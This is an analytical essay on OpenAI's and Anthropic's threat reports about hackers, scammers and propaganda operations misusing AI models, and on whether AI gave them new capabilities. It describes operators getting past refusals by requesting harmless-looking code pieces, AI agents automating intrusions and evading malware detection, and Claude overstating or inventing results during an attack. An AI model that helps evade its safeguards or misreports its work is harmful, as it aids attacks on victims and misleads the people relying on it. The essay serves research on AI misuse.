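# OpenAI's 2025 threat reports and the claim that attackers add AI to existing methods

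## What the 2025 reports are and what they conclude

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bans people who use its models for hacking, fraud, surveillance or covert propaganda, and since February 2024 it has published reports on some of them. The first report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), covered five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The next reports covered propaganda campaigns, and in 2025 OpenAI began to report on scams as well.

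OpenAI published three threat reports in 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) came out on February 21 with eight case studies, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) followed on June 5 with ten. The third report, released on October 7, was also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). By then, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since the series began. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so readers can't infer from the mix how common each kind of misuse is.

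Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, is the first-listed author of all three reports, with three co-authors in February, four in June and six in October. His background is in propaganda rather than computing. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded conversation with the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto, he describes studying medieval literature, reporting from Eastern Europe and then teaching himself how fake accounts worked. He went on to lead investigations at the research firm Graphika and threat intelligence at Meta. He also devised the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and which the reports use to measure how far propaganda spreads. He had tracked propaganda campaigns for years before ChatGPT existed, so he is well placed to notice when attackers continue to use older methods.

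A *threat actor* is a person or group that OpenAI judged to be using its models for hacking, fraud, surveillance or covert propaganda. This is a judgment because OpenAI often cannot establish who the people are. An *influence operation* is an effort to sway public or political debate while hiding who is speaking. The *gray zone* is OpenAI's name for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, fixing code or building a website. *Uplift* means how much more harm somebody can do with an AI model than with the best other tools available.

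### How OpenAI sets out a case

Most case studies have the same four parts. "Actor" covers who the users appear to be and why OpenAI thinks so. "Behavior" covers how they worked. "Completions" covers the text the model returned in answer to their prompts. "Impact" gives OpenAI's estimate of the effects. The scheme adapts an older "actor, behavior, content" scheme from disinformation research. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) explains that because the cases concern AI, OpenAI looks at completions where other researchers look at content.

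The evidence under "actor" is mostly circumstantial. Users prompt in Chinese and are active during mainland Chinese office hours, or their activity overlaps with what a security firm has already published. In one October case, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had also reportedly sent fraudulent messages to targets. Sometimes the evidence isn't enough to identify the actor. OpenAI wrote that it could not independently attribute a set of Korean-language accounts to North Korean hackers, although the accounts' habits fit what is known of them.

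OpenAI says its models refused openly malicious requests, so much of the evidence its investigators had was work that looked ordinary. Most users who ask for a translation of a friendly message have innocent reasons, but a few are using it for fraud. OpenAI therefore judges patterns of behavior across an account or group of accounts rather than relying on single exchanges.

### What the investigators can and cannot see

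OpenAI wrote in its October 2024 report that threat actors mostly used its models in the middle of an operation, after they had acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, and before they distributed finished posts or malware. Email providers see the earlier stage and social media platforms the later one.

OpenAI's investigators can see that middle stretch in detail. They can read the prompts and replies, then search the web for the same text to find the accounts that posted it. Occasionally a prompt reveals much more than a draft. In one case from OpenAI's June report, users had ChatGPT write what looks like a staff performance review of their own propaganda campaign, including timelines and target platforms. The campaign's posts that OpenAI found online closely matched the review's description.

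Reading the prompts also helps investigators tell real audiences from staged ones, which is harder to do from Instagram alone. OpenAI's February report describes a campaign around Ghana's presidential election whose Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments each. The operators had regularly asked ChatGPT for comments in batches of 30, and investigators found whole batches under single posts. That left perhaps zero to two comments per post as *authentic engagement*, meaning views, likes, replies or shares from real people outside the operation.

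OpenAI usually cannot see what happens to text or code after it leaves ChatGPT. In February, one group of users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool, but OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed it. It also could not tell whether the targets of a romance scam had made the payments mentioned in the scammers' chats, some of them for thousands of dollars. In June, OpenAI could not confirm that a group that had used ChatGPT to polish and translate letters to a US senator ever sent them.

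OpenAI also cannot see how attackers use other companies' models. Nimmo told Sciutto about an influence operation that OpenAI had banned in 2024. Its social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks, then resumed with text that OpenAI's models had not written. Some months later, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had caught the same operation. Nimmo said "we don't have eyes on" where the operators went next.

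OpenAI fills some of these gaps with tips from Meta and other firms, with published research, and with luck, as when scammers sending bulk text messages twice reached one of its own investigators. Still, when OpenAI writes "we found no evidence", that is fairly strong evidence about what ChatGPT supplied, because OpenAI holds those records for the accounts it caught, but much weaker evidence about what the actor managed to do afterwards or with another model.

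### The three conclusions

OpenAI wrote in October that it had caught threat actors "building AI into their existing workflows, rather than building new workflows around AI". This is the *workflow thesis*. Nimmo gave the example of a propaganda operation, which still runs fake social media accounts and still needs fake email addresses to register them. The operators now ask ChatGPT for the posts, where they used to type bad ones by hand. The thesis describes what usually happens and leaves room for exceptions, since OpenAI used the word "repeatedly" and Nimmo spoke of the great majority of the activity.

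OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given threat actors "novel offensive capabilities". In the October summary, this finding appears in a paragraph on hacking and covers only hacking. In the case studies, OpenAI usually judges novelty by whether the model gave users anything they "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". This test does not measure whether a particular user could have found, understood and used those resources without the model. By this standard, a beginner who finishes a task only because ChatGPT explained each step has gained nothing novel, even if the help made a large difference.

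The wording also varies in strength. In its case on one group of Chinese-language hackers, OpenAI wrote flatly that its model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities". Elsewhere in the same case it wrote that it "saw no evidence" of capabilities beyond documented public techniques, which is the version its records can support.

None of the three 2025 summaries contains a general statement about reach. The conclusion that most covert propaganda reached few real people comes from adding up the "impact" paragraphs. In February OpenAI saw no sign of "significant authentic engagement" with posts attacking a Chinese dissident. In June it found "little authentic engagement" with a Chinese operation that argued both sides of American political disputes. In October it found that most posts from an operation on the South China Sea had minimal engagement or none. The pattern is fairly consistent,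 but the cases are selected, and February's include a large exception.

The exception shows why the three conclusions need to be considered separately. A likely Chinese operation used ChatGPT to translate and expand articles critical of the United States. Mainstream news sites in Latin America then published the articles, at least one as sponsored content. Paying a newspaper to carry a message is a much older method than AI, but OpenAI still put the operation in Category 4 of 6 because those sites have many readers. It could not measure how many people read the articles.

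In October 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian operation that used a similarly old method, running a front "think tank" in Latin America. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Text from the model therefore seems to have contributed little to whatever reach the front achieved.

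OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who posed as Chinese immigrants in America and urged a YouTuber to air criticism of the United States. OpenAI called this an apparently novel tactic but found that the campaign gained little authentic engagement.

An attacker's methods and capabilities can also change independently, so evidence for one of OpenAI's conclusions is not automatically evidence for the others. If a hacker kept an old routine but got from a model one component that nobody had ever published, the workflow thesis would hold and the capability finding would fail. The reverse would be true if a gang rebuilt its whole business around automated conversation but used only tricks that every fraud investigator knows.

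### How the conclusions took shape

Before OpenAI published anything about threat actors, it worked with outside security experts to test how useful GPT-4, its leading model at the time, was for hacking. They found that it offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what people could already do with public tools that use no AI. When OpenAI described the first five hacking groups it reported on, in February 2024, it presented their activity as consistent with that result. OpenAI thus acknowledged a small gain, which is compatible with its later statement about novelty because that statement rules out only a new kind of gain.

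The other two conclusions go back to a May 2024 report on propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covers five operations, all of which mixed AI-generated material with older formats such as hand-written posts and copied memes. OpenAI wrote that none of the five seemed to have "meaningfully increased" its audience as a result of OpenAI's services. Because that claim is only about what AI added, it could also be true of an operation that had built a large audience without AI. The 2025 cases mostly address the simpler question of whether any real people were paying attention.

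In October 2024 OpenAI assessed hacking and propaganda together. It said it had seen threat actors experiment with AI, but had no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in their ability to create "substantially new malware or build viral audiences". CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, attributed the sentence to Nimmo and Michael Flossman, who later co-wrote the October 2025 report. That is a high bar, because somewhat new malware or a respectable audience could fall short of it.

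The summaries of the next two reports do not repeat the verdict. The February 2025 summary covers OpenAI's growing investigative work, its vantage point and the value of sharing information. The short notice that accompanied it, by Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, contains no verdict either. The June summary gives the number of cases and countries of origin.

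OpenAI made the point later in both reports, one case at a time. It ended the February chapter on hackers with possible North Korean links by judging that the model's answers either offered no novel capability or were refusals. In June it applied the public-resources test to two sets of China-linked users, in nearly the same words it had used in October 2024 and would use again in October 2025. The repeated wording makes the cases easy to compare, but readers get the verdict without seeing how the investigators looked for public equivalents.

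OpenAI did not state as a general claim that attackers add AI to existing methods until October 2025. It put the claim first among the trends in its report summary and repeated it for fraud, where it wrote of "fitting AI into existing scam playbooks". In an announcement published the same day, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain novel offensive capability from OpenAI's models. That sentence omits the limit to hacking, which is clear in the full report. Flossman made a still broader claim on a call with reporters. WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’* quotes him as saying that investigators saw "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" across every case they had disrupted. Nimmo added on the same call that in AI "evolution moves fast".

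The phrase "bolted AI onto existing workflows" blends two of OpenAI's phrasings, "bolt AI onto old playbooks" from the announcement and "building AI into their existing workflows" from the report. Their meanings differ slightly, because "bolt onto" suggests a minor, easily removed addition, while "building into" can include using AI throughout. The June report gives a clear example of the latter, an old scheme in which people used false identities to get remote technology jobs. OpenAI judged that they had likely built AI into every step, from writing résumés to answering interview questions. The announcement's wording somewhat obscures such extensive use.

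*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, makes the more cautious claim that threat actors tend to combine AI with "more traditional tools", such as websites or social media accounts. That would be true whether or not an operation had reorganized itself around AI.

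## Did hackers and fraudsters gain new capabilities or only speed?

A capability can be new to the world, such as an unpublished way into a computer system. It can be new only to the person who gains it, as when someone who cannot program ends up with working malware. Or an attacker may do the same work as before, only faster or in more languages.

OpenAI's usual test compares the model's help with public sources, which shows whether a capability is new to the world but not whether it is new to the user. For example, a scammer who has never studied Japanese can't keep up a flirtatious chat in the language using public dictionaries and grammar books. To know what the model added, investigators would need to know what the user could already do, and OpenAI's case studies contain only scattered clues about that.

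### The hacking cases

The three 2025 reports contain six case studies of hacking. Three of the cases involve *phishing*, which means sending messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files.

| Case | Help the users sought | Refusals OpenAI described | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible North Korean links (February) | Debugging, research on intrusion tools, phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors | Some, without details | No novel capability |
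| "ScopeCreep", a Russian speaker (June) | Debugging Windows malware, adding features, setting up servers to control it | None | Malware's abilities "not particularly novel" |
| Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda, two hacking groups tied to China (June) | Fixing scripts, running servers, research on US military networks | None | No evidence of help unavailable from public sources |
| Russian-speaking criminals (October) | Parts for malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency | Clearly malicious requests, including some for code to exploit software flaws or record keystrokes | No evidence of help unavailable from public sources |
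| Korean-language accounts (October) | Malware development, phishing drafts, browser and Mac software | None | No evidence of capabilities beyond what is public |
| Chinese-language accounts (October) | Phishing emails in several languages, debugging and modifying tools | None | Greater efficiency, no novel capability |

The refusals had a limited effect. OpenAI found that when the model refused direct requests in the Russian-speaking case, the operator asked for building blocks that also have innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows, and the operator kept returning to the same code, which suggests a competent programmer working faster. But OpenAI's subtitle for the case calls this "vibe-coding", a term for letting a model write code that the user may barely read. If that description is accurate, the operator may not have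 been able to write some of the malware alone.

ScopeCreep is harder to judge. Its developer knew how Windows works internally, but got stuck on routine networking code and pasted error messages into ChatGPT when the malware crashed. The developer opened a new account for each conversation and asked for one small improvement in each. OpenAI concluded that the aim was to speed up development. It found no new features in the finished malware, but that doesn't show whether the developer could have finished it without help. The malware was probably in use, disguised as a popular tool for video gamers, but OpenAI saw no evidence that it had spread widely.

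The Korean-language accounts seemed to belong to a team that had divided up its work, since each account kept to one kind of task. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in a related campaign described by the security firm Trellix. For the accounts with possible North Korean links, OpenAI noted that most of the prompts drew on existing open-source information. In both cases, the model seems more likely to have saved the users time than to have taught them new skills.

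The best outside evidence concerns the Chinese-language accounts, whose activity overlaps with that of a group the security firm Volexity calls UTA0388. Volexity studied the emails and malware the group sent to its targets, while OpenAI saw the accounts use ChatGPT for drafting. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* describes five variants of the group's malware, from basic versions to later ones with encrypted communications. OpenAI saw users ask for help with encrypted communications and noticed that some of their code resembled this malware. ChatGPT therefore probably helped with malware the group used, but neither investigation shows how much.

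Even with ChatGPT's help, the group was not especially careful. OpenAI described the users as technically competent but unsophisticated. They discussed fine points of encryption and then used a simple, unchanging key. They had ChatGPT adjust the tone and regional vocabulary of their emails, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. Eventus Security, a vendor that summarized the findings on UTA0388, listed nonsensical emails among the signs of AI use. OpenAI thought the group mainly gained better language, faster routine coding and quicker fixes when something failed. Those gains are mostly speed, but if nobody in the group could write Japanese, convincing Japanese emails were a new capability.

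### Scams that changed little and still took money

OpenAI divides scams into a "ping" (the first contact with a stranger), a "zing" (stirring up excitement or fear) and a "sting" (extracting money). OpenAI introduced these terms in June 2025 with "Wrong Number", an operation probably based in Cambodia that offered people high pay for trivial online tasks. One offer was more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, when some sellers charged less than $10 for a thousand likes. Recruits watched their supposed earnings grow, and then the scammers asked them for a deposit or fee to unlock larger rewards.

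The operators of this scheme worked in Chinese and used ChatGPT mainly to translate their chats with people in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. Some of their standard introductory messages did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI concluded in October that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI primarily for scale and efficiency. One operation, probably Cambodian, invited targets to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen fictitious investors discussed their trades. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. A scam center in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office work, such as drawing up schedules and assigning dormitory places.

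These cases are fairly good evidence that attackers add AI to existing methods, because the tricks and the order of the steps are old. But "efficiency" may understate the benefit. A gang of Chinese speakers that can now converse in Kinyarwanda can defraud people it couldn't reach before, even though AI may be only a small improvement over hiring interpreters or using older translation software.

Scams can do harm even when their methods aren't new. OpenAI thought that the romance scammers in its February report had probably defrauded at least some of their targets, and in the Wrong Number case it saw "employees" demanding refunds, which implies that they had paid. Many attempts failed, as some targets told the scammers to leave them alone and others stopped replying. But a scam can succeed despite many failed attempts when each extra conversation takes very little effort.

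The same is true of "False Witness", a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report. Scammers posed as lawyers who could recover fraud victims' money, and charged fees in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to make fake bar association membership cards. Their messages suggested that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. The FBI had publicly warned that the scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

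OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. But this compares only the number of uses, and one successful fraud can take more money from victims than many correct warnings save.

### Fake employees and an automated receptionist

The fake IT workers in OpenAI's February and June 2025 reports are a harder case for the claim that attackers add AI to existing methods. Their old scheme of getting remote jobs under false identities also relies on accomplices in the United States, who receive the company laptops so that the workers appear to be there. OpenAI found that the behavior matched schemes others had tied to North Korea, but it could not establish who these users were or where they lived.

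In OpenAI's February cases, the workers kept using ChatGPT after they appeared to have won jobs. They used it to write code, solve technical problems, message their colleagues and invent cover stories for avoiding video calls or working at odd hours. By June, the main operators were trying to generate résumés automatically from job descriptions, and others, possibly contractors, were using ChatGPT to complete applications.

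A capable programmer could use this help to hold several jobs at once, which would be a gain in speed. Someone who could not otherwise do the work would gain a new capability, and with it a salary and access to a company's systems. OpenAI's evidence is consistent with both possibilities. Checking whether the help was already available from public sources can't distinguish them, because everything an ordinary software job requires is public. The claim that attackers add AI to existing methods holds here only in the sense that the scheme has the same stages as before.

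The "Date Bait" scam, described in the February 2026 report, used software to run one of its stages. OpenAI called its mixture of manual prompting and automation unusual. The scammers, very likely in Cambodia, bought social media ads for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men with expensive tastes. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each target what kind of woman he wanted to meet and then directed him to the messaging app Telegram. Human operators and automated replies continued the conversation there until a human "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of tasks.

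The scammers automated the early conversations, most of which presumably lead nowhere, and used people for the stage where money changed hands. The center still had supervisors and separate departments for finding targets and receiving them. OpenAI estimated that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Its evidence came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those inputs suggested income of thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify the figures. It also thought targeted advertising was a key reason people responded. This case is about as close as any of OpenAI's fraud cases to a business built around AI, and it still depended on paid ads and human persuasion.

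### Intrusions in which AI did most of the work

In two of the hacking cases in OpenAI's 2025 reports, users looked into more ambitious uses of AI. Someone in the Vixen and Keyhole Panda case researched how a model could run a *penetration test*, a trial break-in, by reading each result and choosing the next step. In the other, the Chinese-language group explored using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to find phishing targets and write to each of them automatically. OpenAI could not confirm that the phishing plan went any further.

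In November 2025, a month after OpenAI said that attackers were adding AI to existing methods, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described hackers who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the hackers automated 80–90% of the intrusion work and targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) noted that they breached only a small number of these organizations.

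Claude also made mistakes that limited its usefulness. Anthropic reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. Some outside experts doubted that the case was so different from earlier attacks. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, objected that the attackers weren't inventing anything new.

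Beaumont's objection applies more to the capability finding than to the workflow thesis. Hackers can use familiar methods and still reorganize their work so that software does most of the steps while people supervise. That is hard to describe as adding AI to an existing workflow, unless "workflow" means only the sequence of steps, regardless of who performs them. OpenAI never says which meaning it intends. If it means the sequence, the thesis is easier to defend but much less informative, because an almost fully automated attack would also confirm it.

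In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reached much the same conclusion as OpenAI. It found that attackers using Google's Gemini models were becoming more productive but not yet developing novel capabilities. By November, Google was describing malware that called on AI while it ran, whereas in OpenAI's cases AI had mostly helped people write malware. One program, which Google had seen in real operations, used AI to search infected computers for more secrets to steal. Another, which used Gemini to modify its own code, was still experimental.

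In a later report, available by June 2026, Google still describes attackers using AI to "augment various phases of the attack lifecycle", which resembles the workflow thesis, but the phases now include developing ways to exploit software flaws and executing commands autonomously. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports Google's finding that state-backed groups had come to rely on language models as "essential tools" for researching and targeting victims. Attackers can rely on AI to carry out existing methods, so this finding doesn't refute OpenAI, but it does make "bolt-on" a poor description.

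### What the 2026 cases change

OpenAI has published little in 2026 that tests its verdict on hacking. Its June report and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, both cover influence operations. The most detailed new evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so they show what some attackers can now do but not what most attackers do.

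Anthropic partly agrees with OpenAI. It wrote that the attacks were familiar and none depended on an entirely novel technique, but that their economics had changed because attackers now delegated to AI much of the labor that used to require a well-resourced team. In one theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, AI agents did nearly all of the work, collecting login tokens covering more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security software had detected its malware and, if so, rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected. The group's human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions.

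At this scale, greater speed becomes harder to distinguish from a new capability. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organizations, broke into at least 14 of them, and built a searchable database of stolen personal information with tens of millions of entries. A large team could have done this before, but one person probably could not have.

Anthropic goes further, writing that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases support this less clearly than the headline suggests. One group included two computing undergraduates at a Chinese university, but one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The activist had built custom scanning software. These people were not complete beginners, and Anthropic doesn't establish how much they could have done without Claude.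 The ShinyHunters cases are better evidence of a gain in ability, because Anthropic found that operators often didn't understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI.

Two of the cases are also evidence against the claim that AI offers attackers nothing new to the world. The group that included the students ran automated research into security products and found several unknown vulnerabilities, which it confirmed in its own lab. The activist used Claude to develop and debug an attack on an undocumented flaw in website software, and the attack worked against at least four sites. Anthropic can fairly call the general technique familiar, since people have searched for unknown flaws for decades, but nobody could have looked up these particular flaws in public sources. By the test OpenAI applied to ChatGPT in 2025, AI therefore gave these attackers a novel capability.

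This suggests that OpenAI's finding describes a particular period rather than a lasting limit on what AI can give attackers. The finding may still be right about OpenAI's own 2025 cases, which involved other users and earlier models. None of Anthropic's hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so less capable models were enough to help attackers find unpublished flaws.

People still made the most important decisions in these operations, including whom to attack and how to profit. Attacks in which AI acted more autonomously were not reliably more damaging. Anthropic found that humans had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

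## How far the influence operations spread

A covert propaganda campaign usually has to reach people before it can influence them. OpenAI measures reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts operations by whether their material stays on one platform or travels across several, and by whether it stays in one community or spreads through many:

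- **Category 1:** one community on one platform.
- **Category 2:** one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
- **Category 3:** several communities on several platforms.
- **Category 4:** mainstream media amplify the material.
- **Category 5:** celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Category 6:** the operation triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

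Nimmo's scale measures spread rather than changed minds because the effects of influence operations are hard to measure, even for the people who run them, and outside investigators usually don't know what the operators wanted to achieve. Investigators can see spread as soon as a post goes up, and other people can check their findings. The scale therefore compares the probable impact of different operations, and an operation with a high rating may not have persuaded anybody.

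OpenAI's wording differs slightly from Nimmo's. In its 2025 reports, Category 2 usually means activity on several platforms with little sign that real people picked it up. An operation can move from Category 1 to Category 2 just by opening accounts on a second site, so the difference between the two lowest categories shows little about how many people were paying attention. STORM-2035, a likely Iranian operation, used X, Instagram and websites in 2024. When its operators returned in 2025, they posted only on X, and OpenAI rated the operation Category 1.

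Nimmo is also the first-listed author on the 2025 reports that apply his scale. He knows the criteria well, but borderline cases still require judgment, and OpenAI assigns the ratings itself. The company benefits from low ratings because they suggest that misuse of its product did little harm, but it publishes many of the follower and view counts behind them, which readers can use to dispute a rating.

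### The eleven ratings from 2025

The table covers three operations from OpenAI's February report, six from June and two from October.

| Operation | Likely origin | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored Discontent (February) | China | Articles on Latin American news sites | 4 |
| Iranian nexus (February) | Iran | 157 followers on its main X account | Low 2 |
| Ghana election (February) | Company with offices in Ghana and the UAE | About 900,000 Instagram followers, many probably fake | 2 |
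| Sneer Review (June) | China | About 10,000 views for a typical tweet, possibly inflated | Low 3 if the engagement was real |
| High Five (June) | Philippines | No reactions to most comments | 2 |
| VAGue Focus (June) | China | 17,000 followers on an account probably taken from someone else | Low 2, public activity only |
| Helgoland Bite (June) | Russia | 1,755 Telegram subscribers and over 27,000 X followers | High 2 |
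| Uncle Spam (June) | China | Few or no likes on most X posts | 2 |
| STORM-2035 (June) | Iran | 150–350 views and no likes for a typical tweet | 1 |
| Stop News (October) | Russia | About 5,100 views per YouTube video | 2 |
| Nine—emdash Line (October) | China | Replies often only from its own accounts | 2 |

Nine of the eleven operations are in Category 2 or below. None of OpenAI's first five propaganda cases scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

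### How OpenAI discounts fake engagement

Many of these operations wrote replies to their own posts, so the comment count on a post can be badly misleading. Sneer Review posted a TikTok video that falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments for the video, which displayed 199, so the operators probably wrote most of them.

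It's still unclear how many people watched. Two of the operation's TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, but OpenAI can't tell from ChatGPT's records whether those likes came from real people. There was also reason to doubt the likes on Facebook, where one video had over 1,000 likes but no comments and only 21 shares, on a page with no followers. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3, assuming the figures from X and TikTok were authentic, and said it would lower the rating if more evidence emerged that they were not.

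In the Ghana case, the operators had requested comments in sets of 30, which already showed that the replies were staged. To check the Instagram account's 900,000 followers, OpenAI used Instagram's transparency settings and found that 54% of them also followed one account about Australian legislation. Half a million people interested in Ghanaian politics are very unlikely to have found that account independently. The overlap doesn't explain the other 400,000 or so followers, but the campaign had only about 1,500 followers on X and a similar number on YouTube, so a large real audience on Instagram is hard to believe. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be certain.

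High Five, an operation OpenAI connected to a Philippine marketing company, posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook but drew little engagement. Its operators wanted to flood the comment sections of news outlets with support for President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. None of the comments OpenAI found received more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. Under one news report, the operators generated several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments.

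The ratings also depend on evidence from outside OpenAI. In October 2024 the company rated Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, as Category 3, largely because several British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category 2.

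By then the operators were using AI more elaborately, with ChatGPT writing scripts for short news videos and other companies' tools apparently producing an artificial newsreader to present them. The most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them. The operation's main X account had 172 followers.

### Propaganda in the news media

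Sponsored Discontent, the operation that placed anti-American articles in Latin American media, was the only 2025 case that OpenAI put above Category 3. OpenAI listed 19 articles connected with it, on news sites in Peru, Mexico, Ecuador and Spain. One was labeled as sponsored, but the operators may have paid for others too, because they used ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organization.

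Counting a paid article as breakout is reasonable if a Category 4 rating measures possible exposure. Readers may see the article whether or not the operators paid for it, and the newspaper's name may make it more credible. The rating is weak evidence that the propaganda appealed to anyone, because a paid article shows only that the operators had money to buy the space. If an editor had chosen to publish it, the operators would have fooled someone whose job is to judge what readers should see.

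Two operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report also reached the low end of Category 4 through news sites. One of them, "Trolling Stone," defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its users worked from several countries, and one in Pakistan had connections to a business that runs such campaigns for hire. Their Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have published some of their articles. OpenAI could not confirm how the outlets came to accept them.

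The other operation, "No Bell", probably originated in Russia and placed articles on African news sites. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. ChatGPT helped write what readers saw, but the articles reached them because of the false scholar and the willingness of news sites to publish him.

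"Fish Food", from the same report, reached only the top of Category 3, although its potential audience was far larger. The operators supplied text to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI kept the operation below Category 4 because it saw no mainstream news outlet amplify the material. A few articles on regional news sites can therefore rate higher than social media posts with a huge following, because the scale ranks operations by the kinds of boundary they cross, not by audience size.

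### Why some posts reached many more people

One of Fish Food's operators had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were more likely to explain the difference than AI authorship.

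This comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The six tweets had different wording, and some accounts may have had more active followers than others. AI wrote all six tweets, so the comparison can't show whether human writers would have done better or worse. It does show that the same model, given the same prompt, can produce both a widely seen tweet and one that almost nobody sees.

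Nimmo had made a similar point two years earlier. Bond (2024) reports him saying that AI could increase the volume of propaganda and improve translations, but did not solve the main problem of getting it in front of people credibly. He also warned against complacency, because operations that have failed for years can suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

### Later ratings in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two campaigns that probably came from China, which CyberScoop says were rated Category 1 and Category 2. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the Category 1 campaign, which posted comments and cartoons on X attacking American trade and technology policy. Accounts in the same network also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI was a target of this campaign and could have been tempted to exaggerate the threat, but it found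 no evidence that the claims had spread beyond X.

The other campaign criticized American data centers. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the operators posed as Americans and blamed AI for higher electricity bills, often linking to real news stories. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI is not neutral on this subject, since it has sought large sums to build data centers. OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving American opposition to data centers, and the campaign's Category 2 rating would have given little support to such a claim.

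Later operations relied on fake or misleading institutions. In August, OpenAI reported that Russian operators had used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community supposedly based in Israel. Its website claimed famous scholars as experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that the site had copied 34 from elsewhere. The campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, but most of its social media posts had few views. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

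OpenAI thought the institute's infrastructure mattered more than its audience, because operators could expand the infrastructure later. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also describes the institute's reach as modest. It adds that UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute, though the institute's website still claimed the partnership. Such a false reputation could be useful to propagandists long before it attracts many readers, but the Breakout Scale does not measure it.

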